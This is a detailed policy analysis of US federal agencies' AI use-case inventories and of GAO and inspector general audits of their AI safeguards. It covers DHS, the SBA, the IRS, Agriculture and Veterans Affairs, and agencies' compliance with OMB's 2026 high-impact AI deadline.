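The inspector general attributed the problem to weak checking. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the finding that the department and its agencies "did not have a formalized process to identify, review, and validate data" for their AI reports. The department also had little evidence for its conclusion that its AI met federal requirements, so auditors could not retrace the judgments behind its earlier declarations of compliance.

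The rest of the audit examined how the department oversees the AI systems it knows about. The department's privacy office reviews whether programs follow privacy law and policy, but it had no formal process for identifying which reviews were due, ranking them or making sure that staff finished them. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but had not finalized it. Both offices were short of resources. The department had also written an AI strategy in 2020 without a plan for carrying it out.

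Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general identified 20 areas for improvement and that the department agreed with all the findings. The inspector general wanted every part of the department to use one process for identifying, assessing and tracking its AI. The inspector general also credited the department with progress, including a Chief AI Officer, several working groups and assessments of the AI its agencies were using. The department had a more developed system for governing AI than many agencies, but it still overlooked face recognition at ICE.

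### An agency that reported no AI

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of three agencies in GAO's 2023 review that reported having no AI. GAO recorded the answer and made no recommendation to SBA. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, shows that the answer was wrong, because SBA had adopted a machine learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs.

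The agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, and officials gave different reasons for different years. For 2021 through 2023, they said the agency believed it had no AI it needed to report publicly. Officials had asked about AI use only within the office of the Chief Information Officer, so they missed the fraud system. In 2024, the agency set up a form to collect AI uses from every office.

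The form worked at least in part, since the agency had an internal list of 21 uses by the end of 2024. Its website said that it would publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, whether the agency had sent the list to OMB, or whether any policy governed the process. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI in March 2025 while new leaders reviewed it. It published its first AI inventory on March 12, 2026, about two months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The inventory lists seven uses, all with operational dates in 2025, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the agency had seven AI systems running. Officials told GAO, however, that all seven were still in early development and had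 no end users, which is why they considered the pause still in effect.

GAO's one recommendation was that the agency write down who is responsible for the inventory and how the process works. The agency agreed, and GAO's page for the report lists the recommendation as open.

On May 4, 2026, the day GAO published the report, Representative Hillary Scholten introduced a bill to make the Small Business Administration (SBA) carry out the recommendation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026) would give the agency 45 days after enactment to send Congress a plan that assigns responsibility for the inventory and sets a timeline. Later that month, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a separate bill from Representatives Brad Finstad and George Latimer that would require the agency to report to Congress each year on its use of AI. Finstad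 called it a "commonsense oversight measure", according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA*.

Scholten's bill would require the agency to follow a law that has applied to it since 2022 and, like that law, sets no penalty for missing the deadline. It could still help because it would require a named official with a written procedure, which the agency lacked in 2024. It would also require a yearly report to Congress, giving the committee a fixed date to check whether the agency had reported.

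### AI inside contracts at the IRS

The IRS had done far more than the SBA. It had an AI policy, an internal inventory and a small governance team. In June 2025, the inventory listed 126 active uses, up from 10 in the first list of August 2022. GAO found that part of the growth came from the IRS discovering AI it already had. Forty-three uses began before August 2022 but did not enter the inventory until 2023 or later.

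If the IRS had 10 listed uses and at least 43 unlisted ones, its first list covered roughly a fifth of the AI uses that officials later found. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the rules may have exempted some of the 43 at the time and the definition of reportable AI changed between years. It could also be lower, because uses that ended before anyone recorded them would not appear in any later list.

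Some delays in adding systems to the inventory were long. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats among users of its computer systems, but the system entered the inventory only in June 2025, more than two and a half years later.

Other tools were missing from the inventory altogether. ID.me, a contractor, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities, including through biometric identification. IRS officials told GAO they had not known the company was using AI. The Criminal Investigation unit had several contracted tools that use AI to gather online information and help build criminal cases, and none was listed.

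The unit's officials explained that OMB's 2024 instructions had not made clear whether commercial tools counted, and said they planned to submit seven more uses under the clearer 2025 instructions. They also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. GAO responded that the unit could describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate, restricted one.

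The auditors also found at least one fault in 62 of the existing entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Some of the disputes were about how to count uses. The IRS had built a tool for choosing tax returns to audit for research, and two other units later used it to pick returns for audits of suspected noncompliance. The inventory listed all three uses as one entry, which IRS officials defended because the goals were similar. This approach would apply one decision to audits of different groups of taxpayers, but GAO argued that each setting had its own risks and might need its own decision on whether the use was high-impact.

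Errors like these can affect safeguards that rely on the inventory. In fall 2024, the IRS was using deployment dates from its inventory to decide which systems to review first for an OMB deadline. After GAO pointed out that some of the dates were wrong, the IRS corrected them, which allowed it to prioritize some of the reviews and meet OMB's requirements. Officials who schedule reviews from an inventory will also miss any system that is not on it.

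In early 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries because staff cuts had shrunk the governance team. By May, the team was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none. That seems partly right, since reviewers can at least see that a system exists. GAO made eight recommendations, including a proper quality check and a search of existing contracts, and the IRS agreed to all of them. In February 2026, while reviewing GAO's draft, the IRS issued a new policy with clearer rules for contracted and sensitive AI.

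### Lawful omissions and breaches

An AI use can be absent from a public inventory for lawful reasons. The IRS's numbers show how far the lawful exclusions go:

| IRS uses | Number |
|---|---|
| Active uses in the internal inventory, June 2025 | 126 |
| Marked sensitive only | 46 |
| Marked exempt research only | 10 |
| Marked both sensitive and exempt research | 9 |
| Left for possible publication | 61 |
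| Published individually in the Treasury's January 2026 inventory | 25 |

The public could read about 25 of the IRS's 126 AI uses, or 20 percent. The IRS had a stated legal ground for withholding 65 of the other 101. Sensitive uses include those whose description would reveal how the agency enforces tax law. Under the June 2025 rules, a research project was exempt if nobody was using it to control or significantly influence decisions about people or organizations and the agency had no approved agreement to put it into operation.

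The other 36 are harder to classify. Some may have ended between June and January, since the IRS retired several tools in that period. Others may be ordinary commercial products, which agencies can report collectively. But IRS officials told GAO that some uses were left off the public list because their system owners asked for that or because the Treasury withheld them. A system owner's request is not in itself a legal ground for omission. GAO did not publish the reason for each of the 36 omissions, which an auditor would need to separate the lawful ones from the breaches.

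An agency that may withhold an AI use from the public must still record it internally. The IRS's own policy required every application of AI to be in its internal inventory, with few exceptions. The Criminal Investigation unit may well have been entitled to keep its tools off the public list, but it broke the rule by not telling the IRS's AI governance team about them. The ID.me tools also belonged in the inventory, even though officials had not realized that they contained AI.

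The SBA's fraud system is a clearer breach, because GAO found that the agency could have reported it publicly. The 13 uses that Homeland Security documented a year or more late are also clearer breaches.

### Why audits find only a minimum

To compile an inventory, a central office asks each part of the agency what AI it uses and lists the answers. An auditor who checks that list by asking the same offices whether it is complete depends on the same people's knowledge and candor. An official who does not know that a vendor's product contains AI will give the auditor the same wrong answer.

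In 2023, GAO's auditors accepted the SBA's report that it had no AI. They found the fraud system only when they examined that one agency closely, and even then their 2026 report said the SBA had failed to report "at least one" use. The 2026 report also mentions GovCon Match, a public tool that used machine learning to match small businesses with federal buyers, but does not specify when it ran or whether it belonged in an earlier inventory.

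The largest gap in the inventories is AI that agencies acquire through contracts. About 80 percent of the uses in the IRS inventory involve a contract, but as of May 2025, procurement officials had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. Keyword searches can find only some of this AI because contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology.

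Agencies use some AI that they did not buy under a separate contract. In 2021, GAO asked federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers about face recognition, and 20 said they owned or used it. GAO found that most did not track their employees' use of systems owned by others, such as state and local governments and private companies. By November 2023, ten of the 13 agencies that GAO had told to start tracking this use had done so. Without tracking, an agency's inventory staff and inspector general have no list of these systems to check the inventory against.

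An audit that finds seven missing tools therefore shows that at least seven were missing, and one that finds none may only show that the auditors had no source besides the inventory. Comparing agencies by the number of omissions found is also risky, because the number depends on how hard the auditors looked. Homeland Security's total of 66 omissions is partly due to a thorough inspector general.

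Auditors could estimate how complete an inventory is by sampling contracts. Suppose an auditor picks 500 contracts at random, reads each one, questions the vendors, and finds that 40 involve AI the agency should have listed. If 28 of the 40 are in the inventory, it covers about 70 percent of contracted AI, subject to sampling error. This method would still miss tools that staff built or borrowed. GAO drew no such sample at the IRS or the SBA, so its findings there are examples and can't be used to estimate a rate.

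In 2025, the IRS began using contract management software that uses AI to search the full text of its contracts. The software is listed in the AI inventory. The IRS may be able to use it to find other AI in those contracts, but GAO found that, as of May 2025, procurement officials had no plans to do so.

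## Inspector general tests of AI safeguards

An agency can list an AI system accurately and still run it without testing it. Checking for safeguards requires picking a system from the list and asking for its test results, its impact assessment and the name of the official who accepted the risk. In 2025 and 2026, inspectors general looked for such evidence at the Department of Agriculture, the IRS, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the health care arm of Veterans Affairs, and all of them found safeguards missing or undocumented. They examined few systems closely, so their findings are limited evidence about the rest of the government.

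### Seven requirements at Agriculture

The Department of Agriculture uses AI to estimate corn and soybean yields, identify supply chain risks and make recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls*. The USDA Office of Inspector General inspected the department's AI between July 2025 and March 2026 and issued its report on May 12. The inspectors used the 2024 inventory, which had 82 operating uses, because the department did not publish its 2025 inventory until January 2026. They interviewed officials, requested documents and scored the department on seven requirements of M-25-21:

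| Requirement | Deadline | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Chief AI Officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Update agency policies | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Develop a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Publish an AI use case inventory | Yearly | Yes |
| Apply the minimum risk management practices to high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

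The department met four of the seven requirements, or 57 percent, but that score counts the appointment of one official as much as safeguards on every high-impact system the department runs. The inspectors also chose which requirements to score, and they left out the one to convene an AI governance board. The split between successes and failures is more informative than the total. Three of the four successes are public documents, so reporters or academics could have noticed if they were missing. The three failures concern internal policies and safeguards, which outsiders rarely see.

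The inspectors passed the department on its inventory even though they could not verify it. They warned that relying on self-reports, which the department last requested on September 2, 2025, can create "a false sense of security". A stricter inspector could have failed the department, because its own regulations require a complete and accurate inventory of its information systems.

The inspectors marked the April 2026 safeguards deadline as missed based on fieldwork that ended in March. The finding is still almost certainly right. The inspectors discussed their results with officials on April 23, and on May 7 the department replied that it would need until September 30 to require an impact assessment for all its AI uses. It had not yet worked out which of its systems were high-impact, so it could hardly have applied the safeguards to all the high-impact ones.

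### Eight sampled uses and a count of all 82

The inspectors read descriptions of the department's AI uses and picked eight that seemed to meet OMB's definition of high-impact AI. They asked for records showing how the department had classified each one. The Office of the Chief Information Officer had not performed or documented those classification reviews. Officials also told the inspectors that they had not updated or written any policies to deal with AI.

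The inspectors chose these eight uses by judgment, so the results can't be generalized to the other 74. Even a random sample of eight would have been imprecise. If 24 of the 82 uses had documented reviews, about one in twenty random samples of eight would include none of them.

The eight uses, chosen by judgment, were the ones that seemed to need a review most, so a sensible office would have reviewed them first. None had been reviewed, and the office admitted to having no AI policies. This is good evidence that the department had no working process for classifying its AI, but weak evidence about how many of the 82 uses are high-impact or how many are unsafe.

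The inspectors also checked whether all 82 uses had an authorization to operate (ATO). They found that 73 went into operation without an ATO and did not appear in the department's security tracking tool. Another two had an ATO but lacked the required documents in the tool. The remaining seven, or 9 percent of the total, had both the ATO and the documents.

This count has no sampling error, but it covers only the uses that staff reported. The inspectors were also worried about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the IT department's approval. Including those tools would probably raise the share of the department's AI without an ATO above the 89 percent found among reported uses.

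The count may also overstate noncompliance, since an ATO can cover a larger system that contains the AI. Some of Agriculture's 73 uses may run on cloud products that have passed a government security review elsewhere. In its reply, the department mentioned FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, as a possible substitute for a new risk assessment. But its own regulation also requires an ATO for contractors' systems and cloud services, and the department did not dispute the count.

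That regulation dates from 2014, so unfamiliar AI rules cannot explain the failure. The inspectors blamed the department for putting AI adoption ahead of controls. An ATO covers only security, so a system with a valid ATO may still be inaccurate or discriminatory. M-25-21 therefore requires other tests.

### What Agriculture promised to do

The department's reply gave a plan and a date for each of the four recommendations:

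| Recommendation | The department's plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Review AI uses for high impact | Require a standard impact assessment form for every AI use | September 30, 2026 |
| Update policies to cover AI | Review IT policies and revise them where needed | December 31, 2026 |
| Keep the inventory current | Add an AI checklist to all IT purchases, for the Chief AI Officer or a delegate to approve or deny | June 30, 2026 |
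| Assess risk and decide on an ATO before AI runs on the network | Create a process to review systems when staff add AI to them | December 31, 2026 |

The checklist would help with AI in contracts, where GAO found the largest gaps at the IRS. It would do little about tools that staff build themselves or use for free online, so it would miss much of the shadow AI that worried the inspectors.

The plan for ATOs has a more serious gap. It covers systems that already have an ATO and new systems that need one, but not uses already running without one, unless they are part of a larger system that has an ATO. The department could therefore carry out its plan in full and leave most of the 73 uses as they are.

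The inspectors' four recommendations don't include switching off any AI, although OMB tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the safeguards. The inspectors may have thought this premature because nobody had yet determined which uses were high-impact. To close the recommendations, the department mostly has to submit documents, such as a copy of the checklist and the new regulation. It has a year from the inspectors' acceptance of its plans to do this, so it could miss every date in its reply and still meet its own rules for responding to an inspection.

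### Five AI uses at the IRS

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent office that audits the IRS, looked for records of the tests themselves. It issued report 2026208059, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes the results. The auditors asked whether the IRS had checked the quality of the data behind its high-impact AI and whether the data suited the purpose. For instance, a model trained on the tax returns of salaried workers might misjudge a family farm.

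IRS managers and data scientists said that staff had made these checks, but the auditors found testing documents for only one of five uses. The IRS could therefore document its checks for 20 percent of these uses, though it may have checked anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of them. The only evidence that it checked all five comes from the people responsible for the work.

An auditor can sometimes narrow that range, because testing usually leaves evidence such as code, data extracts and dated emails, and another data scientist can repeat a check to see if the result holds. Documents don't prove the testing was good either, since a team can describe its procedures at length and carry them out badly.

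The managers' defense also has limits under OMB's rules, which require a written impact assessment signed by the official who accepts the risk, so a missing assessment is itself a breach. Poor records also cause practical problems, because new staff cannot repeat an undocumented check after the model or the tax law changes. The managers acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but the auditors concluded that the managers had not made it a priority.

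Five uses is a very small sample, and one more set of documents would have doubled the rate to 40 percent. The five may still be a large share of the IRS's high-impact AI uses, because the agency puts few uses in that category. FedScoop found that Treasury classed just one of at least 16 IRS uses involving IT work as high-impact. Bracken does not give the total number of high-impact uses or explain how the auditors chose the five, so the 20 percent rate applies only to those five.

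The IRS's reply on impact assessments is stronger evidence than the sample. The agency told the auditors it would complete the assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. M-25-21 does not allow extensions. Unless waivers or the exemption for pilots covered every late case, the IRS was running high-impact AI that it should have paused. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) also reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some uses. The IRS agreed with the auditors on data quality and said it had already adopted the standard procedures they recommended.

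The IRS policy on AI governance calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and lets a senior official overrule a decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. In November 2024, TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) had already urged the IRS to speed up its new governance structure, and the IRS agreed. A lack of staff may explain part of the delay, since GAO found in March 2026 that cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools.

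The 2024 evaluation also recommended that the IRS search its network traffic logs for visits to outside generative AI sites and block more of those sites. Searching the logs can detect unapproved use without asking people about it. Agriculture's inspectors could have searched the department's logs to estimate the amount of shadow AI on its network.

### A disputed fraud pilot at the SBA

The Small Business Administration (SBA) inspector general published a management advisory, a short report warning managers of a problem, on September 28, 2026. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had taken "initial steps" but had not convened its AI governance board, finished an AI strategy or written a generative AI policy. The board was due in July 2025 and the strategy in September 2025. The inspector general also told the agency to finalize and publish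 its compliance plan.

The SBA had done better under the previous rules, publishing a compliance plan or a statement of no covered AI by October 2024, as had the other large agencies that Wang and colleagues checked. Filing the required documents one year is therefore weak evidence that an agency will do so the next, particularly when a new administration replaces the rules. SBA managers said they had spent the past year improving IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability.

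These findings don't depend on a sample, and by producing one set of minutes the agency could have disproved the finding that its board had not met. Whether a particular system was high-impact was harder to settle. The inspector general believed that a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. SBA managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Bracken links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company.

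OMB's definition of high-impact AI applies even when a human is in the loop, and it presumes that tools for detecting benefits fraud are high-impact. Pandemic loans, many of which the government forgave, are close to benefits. The managers may have reasoned that the model only suggests which loans to examine and that investigators decide what to do. That argument has some force if investigators gather their own evidence on every loan. But the inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so an official probably did not write the careful determination needed to rebut the presumption.

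The managers could also have relied on the exemption for small, short pilots, but the SBA announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency had by then suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud. Some or all of those suspensions may have come from other investigations rather than the model. Still, the total shows how many people a misclassification could affect, because the safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI.

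The pilot was also missing from the SBA's public inventory, possibly because the agency signed the contract in January 2026 and the inventory covers 2025. However, GAO had criticized the SBA for failing to report an earlier system for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close them when the SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out.

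### An early warning about chatbots in veterans' clinics

The Veterans Affairs inspector general published a warning in 2026, before finishing its review, so that health officials would know about the risk from generative AI. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the department's hospitals and clinics, lets staff use patient health information with two AI chat tools, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which the department built for its employees. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the inspector general found the health administration had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from generative AI. The officials who authorized the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

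The inspector general pointed out that such tools can produce wrong or incomplete answers. For example, a summary of a patient's record might omit an allergy, and a doctor who relied on it could prescribe the wrong drug. Neither tool could search the web, so their medical information could be out of date.

The department responded that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff make all decisions about care. This matters for whether the tools are high-impact, but it doesn't answer the inspector general's complaint. A doctor who makes every decision can still miss an omission in a summary, and without a tracking system nobody would know how often that happens.

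The warning concerns a potential risk. FEDagent mentions no injured patient, but this is weak reassurance because the mechanism that would have recorded injuries was missing. A review of two tools also can't show whether the department's 215 declared high-impact uses meet the safeguards. A general chat tool may not be among those uses, since its risk depends on what each clinician asks it to do.

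### Audits of how well the AI works

Some auditors examine what a system produces, which avoids the problem of missing paperwork. In a review of IRS chat tools for people who owe taxes, TIGTA found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot did not give enough information or failed to recognize what the user typed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*. The auditors told the managers, who began fixing the problems. TIGTA also made nine recommendations, including that the IRS set standards for measuring whether the chat tools work.

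These failures are real whatever the IRS's files contain, but an error rate can't be calculated from them without the total number of responses. Twenty-nine bad responses would be very serious out of 60 but might be tolerable out of 6,000. The rate would also have to reflect how often taxpayers ask each question, because one bad answer about payment plans could affect more people than twenty about obscure forms.

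The IRS has a better measure for the models that help it choose tax returns to examine, because each examination has a result. Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog, describes a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that found a high percentage of examinations ended with no change to the tax owed. The auditors said the IRS could use these results to improve its AI selection models. An examination without a change does not always mean that the model chose badly, since the examiner may have missed something. Still, a high rate suggests that the IRS wasted work and put taxpayers through unnecessary examinations. An agency could have complete testing documents for a model that performs poorly.

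### Why these audits don't give a governmentwide rate

Inspectors general usually look where they expect problems or where Congress has asked questions, so the four agencies may be worse than average. For example, GAO and a House committee had criticized the SBA's AI reporting only months before its inspector general did. However, agencies that nobody has audited may have the same problems, undetected. The four audits also used different tests, so combining Agriculture's eight uses with the IRS's five would not produce a meaningful sample.

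The favorable findings mostly concern organization. Agriculture had a Chief AI Officer, a compliance plan and a strategy, and the SBA had taken its first steps. Nextgov reported that the Homeland Security inspector general also praised that department for steps such as setting up task forces. None of these findings shows that a particular high-impact system had passed its tests. The closest to a favorable result for a particular system is the one IRS use with detailed testing documents.

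In October 2026, GAO reported that the Defense Department's chief AI office had supported responsible AI work since 2022 but faced problems with staffing and collaboration. The department had counted 378 AI uses by February, but outsiders could not have compiled that figure because the department publishes no inventory. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, since the department had not done so on its own.

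Checking every agency yearly would remove the selection problem. Inspectors general already do this for information security, because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires an annual independent evaluation of each agency's program. M-25-21 has no similar requirement for AI safeguards, so whether anyone examines them depends on each inspector general's priorities and budget.

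## What agencies declared at the April 2026 deadline

Inspectors general examined only a handful of AI systems closely. Agencies' own statements cover hundreds, but the officials who write them are responsible for the systems, and almost nobody checks the answers. An agency's admission that it has not finished testing a system is therefore probably true, and more believable than a claim of success.

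### The 2024 extensions

The safeguards in M-24-10, the Biden-era memo, were due by December 1, 2024. As of December 17, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 AI uses at 37 agencies, 227 of them rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Burgan reported in the trade outlet MeriTalk that 206 of the 227 had received extensions of up to a year. Vota called this a "91 percent non-compliance rate" in *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an analysis for nonprofits written with the AI model Claude.

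The division is correct, but the result is not a noncompliance rate. M-24-10 allowed OMB to grant extensions, so an agency with an extension was following the rule. OMB told agencies in its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) to report extensions alongside waivers. An agency would have broken the rule by running a noncompliant system with neither an extension nor a waiver, and the number of extensions does not show how often that happened. The inventories also include projects still in development, so some of the 227 uses were not running.

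Many systems with extensions also had some safeguards in place. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), the federal chief information officer, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. If 91 percent had extensions and 80 percent had impact assessments, at least 71 percent had both. Still, the extensions show that most of the government's riskiest AI lacked at least one required safeguard when the deadline passed.

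The figure of 206 conflicts with what Homeland Security reported. The department had 34 of the 227 flagged uses, and its Chief AI Officer said OMB had approved five short extensions, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it's using AI*. If the other 29 had no extension, the total could not exceed 198. OMB may have counted extensions for uses missing from the public list, or more than one extension for the same use. The share was probably still high, but 91 percent is too precise.

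The count also left out the Justice Department. By January 23, 2025, OMB had raised the totals to 2,133 uses and 351 flagged ones. The increase of 124 flagged uses equals the number at Justice. Justice had 240 uses in all, but Burgan noted in December that only Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services had reported more than 200, so Justice cannot have filed its full list by then. Including Justice, 59 percent of flagged uses had extensions if Justice received none, and 94 percent did if it received one for every flagged use.

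OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, before the longest extensions expired, and gave the systems they covered until April 3, 2026. Agencies therefore never had to show that they could have finished within the extra year.

### Two growth rates for one inventory

OMB's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. The press reported two very different growth rates because of late additions to the 2024 list. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* compared 3,611 with the December 2024 total of 1,757 and found growth of 105 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* used the revised 2024 total of 2,133, which gives 69 percent. The lower figure is better because the December list was incomplete.

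Neither figure measures how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for 28 percent of the increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun listing research and development projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI. Without NASA, the number of listed uses grew 51 percent. Many listed uses are also not in operation. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, or 29 percent of the total, along with 1,479 in pre-deployment and 314 retired.

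Government Executive counted 56 agencies that submitted something, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41 that documented individual uses. The other 15 may have submitted only a list of ordinary commercial tools or a notice that they had no AI.

### What agencies told FedScoop in April

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards for each high-impact use or safely stop using it. In its reporting guidance, OMB also told them to update their public inventories to reflect the deadline and to publish a summary of every waiver by the same day. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table compares seven agencies' answers with their updated inventories:

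| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards in place; any use that fell short paused or ended | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Proper guardrails on its one high-impact use | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | In compliance | Nine safeguard fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
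| State | No AI uses decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired; two other uses with some safeguards and no information on appeals |
| General Services Administration | No need so far to end any use | No risk categories |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use relabeled as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use without all the safeguards |
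| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses relabeled as not high-impact |

The Environmental Protection Agency and NASA admitted gaps in their inventories. The agencies should have switched off these two systems unless a waiver or the pilot exemption covered them. The NASA spokesperson's account also conflicts with the agency's inventory, and the less flattering account is more credible.

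The Labor Department gave the most complete answer, but it is hard to check because the department's previous inventory did not include risk levels. Outsiders cannot tell how many uses it paused or how many it might once have called high-impact. The General Services Administration's statement is even weaker, because the agency has not sorted its uses by risk and so cannot know whether it needs to end any.

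Veterans Affairs affects any governmentwide rate more than any other agency. It had 94 deployed high-impact uses before the deadline and filled in the fields for 90 of them, or 96 percent, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It reached that rate quickly after leaving fields blank in its earlier inventory. Either the department had already done the work and not reported it, or staff completed a great deal of testing and assessment in a few weeks, or some of the answers are overstated. Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on M-24-10, told FedScoop that the department's 2024 entries explained its protections for veterans in more detail.

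The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) identified no high-impact uses, so they had no safeguards to declare. The SBA's inspector general later disputed the agency's classification of a fraud pilot. FedScoop described the positions of only about half of the 28 agencies, so its inquiry isn't enough to calculate a compliance rate.

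The consolidated inventory looks much worse than these answers. The online register found that, for each safeguard, about 71 percent of the 445 high-impact uses had no answer, and that only 16 uses reported an established appeal process. But agencies must answer only for fully deployed uses, and OMB's file omits some of what agencies posted afterwards. On operator training, for example, Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 318 blanks, and the blank rate among all other agencies was 45 percent. Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses, a better denominator, and found that more than 85 percent lacked some required information. That figure describes the paperwork around the deadline, before some agencies had caught up.

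### The departments that posted nothing

Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation neither replied to FedScoop nor posted updated inventories by the time of its report, though this did not mean the same thing for each department.

Commerce and Transportation had flagged no uses in 2024, and Commerce left the high-impact category out of its 2025 inventory. Health and Human Services (HHS) declared two high-impact uses, both in pre-deployment, so it owed no safeguard answers if the pre-deployment labels were right. One label looks doubtful because, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the entry for iVeri-Fi, an identity-checking tool, also states that a contractor began using it in 2024. The HHS inventory page has a review date of January 29, 2026, and lists no later version.

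Justice had far more high-impact uses to declare, with 114. In January, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk, and FedScoop noted that the FBI had already deployed them. Other parts of the department reported that their safeguards were in progress. It is unclear whether Justice, Commerce or Transportation has published an update since April. Unless Justice finished the work, obtained waivers or stopped the uses, it has been breaking the rule on some of the government's most sensitive AI.

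Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for over 50 days by April, but agencies had known the date for a year. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. The fields don't record when staff finished each step. The department may have finished by April 3 and only reported late, or it may have run noncompliant systems for months, possibly including Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app whose safeguards were unfinished in January.

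Several of the changes reduced what the department had to show:

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its license plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status. It also deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress".
- Customs and Border Protection relabeled a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason and erased its earlier answers.
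- ICE retired two high-impact uses. One was Hurricane Score, which had rated since 2019 how likely noncitizens were to abscond, and the other was a résumé screening tool that it had introduced in January.
- The department removed AskTSA, an assistant for customer service staff, without explanation.

Other changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, the only upgrade. ICE changed a translation tool for immigration interviews from pre-deployment to deployed and gave June 2025 as its start date. The tool was therefore already in use when the January inventory listed it as pre-deployment, and under that label ICE did not have to answer questions about its safeguards.

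Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded in October that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The July update supports that conclusion on relabeling, because reasons were missing, but DHS published much more about its safeguards than it had in January.

### Ways to meet the deadline

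M-25-21 gives an agency several lawful ways to deal with a high-impact system that lacks safeguards, and they differ greatly in how much work they take and what protection they leave:

| Route | What the agency must do | Safeguards that remain | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | Carry out and document every safeguard | All | Veterans Affairs' 90 deployed uses |
| Retire the use | Safely stop it | None needed | ICE's Hurricane Score |
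| Obtain a waiver | Write a risk assessment for the system, report to OMB within 30 days, recertify yearly, publish a summary | All except those waived | Energy's search tool at Los Alamos |
| Change the label | Notify the Chief AI Officer in writing if OMB presumes the use high-impact, and publish a summary | None | Energy's two Copilot tools |
| Call it a pilot | Have the Chief AI Officer certify it and keep it small and short | Those that are practicable | ICE's license plate tool |

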